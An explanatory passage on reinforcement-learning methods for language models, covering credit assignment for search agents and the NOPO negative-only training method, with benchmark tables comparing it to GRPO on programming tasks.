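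In agent tasks, a failed attempt may consist mostly of good steps. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches, 19 sensible, and then misreads the last result. A penalty for the wrong answer applies to all 20. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes work by Deng and colleagues on this problem in search agents. Successful and failed attempts shared many actions, so training suppressed correct behaviour and eventually collapsed. Penalising a specific harmful step avoids this but requires a checker that can recognise the step.

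### When only the failures are reliable

Penalties alone make the most sense when a checker can prove an answer wrong but not right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may have bugs too. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with programs written by Qwen3-4B. On three programming benchmarks, between 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, so rewarding every program that passed would reward many mistakes.

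The NOPO method penalises answers that fail but never rewards answers for passing. It weakens the penalty once an answer is less likely than it was under a reference model. It also multiplies each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed. A group with no passes therefore has no effect, so problems the model can't solve no longer cause random changes to it.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved on two programming benchmarks.

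| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

With 512 attempts, NOPO solved far more problems than GRPO, which solved fewer than the untrained model. GRPO was clearly better with a single attempt, even though some of its rewards went to faulty programs. NOPO overtook it on CodeContests only at eight attempts.

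The safeguards contributed to the result, since penalties without the group weighting did worse on the training benchmark and on others. The checker also has to catch enough failures. When an 8-billion-parameter model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, 97% of its rejections were correct, but it caught only 9% of the wrong answers. This was the only one of ten cases where GRPO solved more problems than NOPO within 16 attempts (77.0% versus 76.5%).
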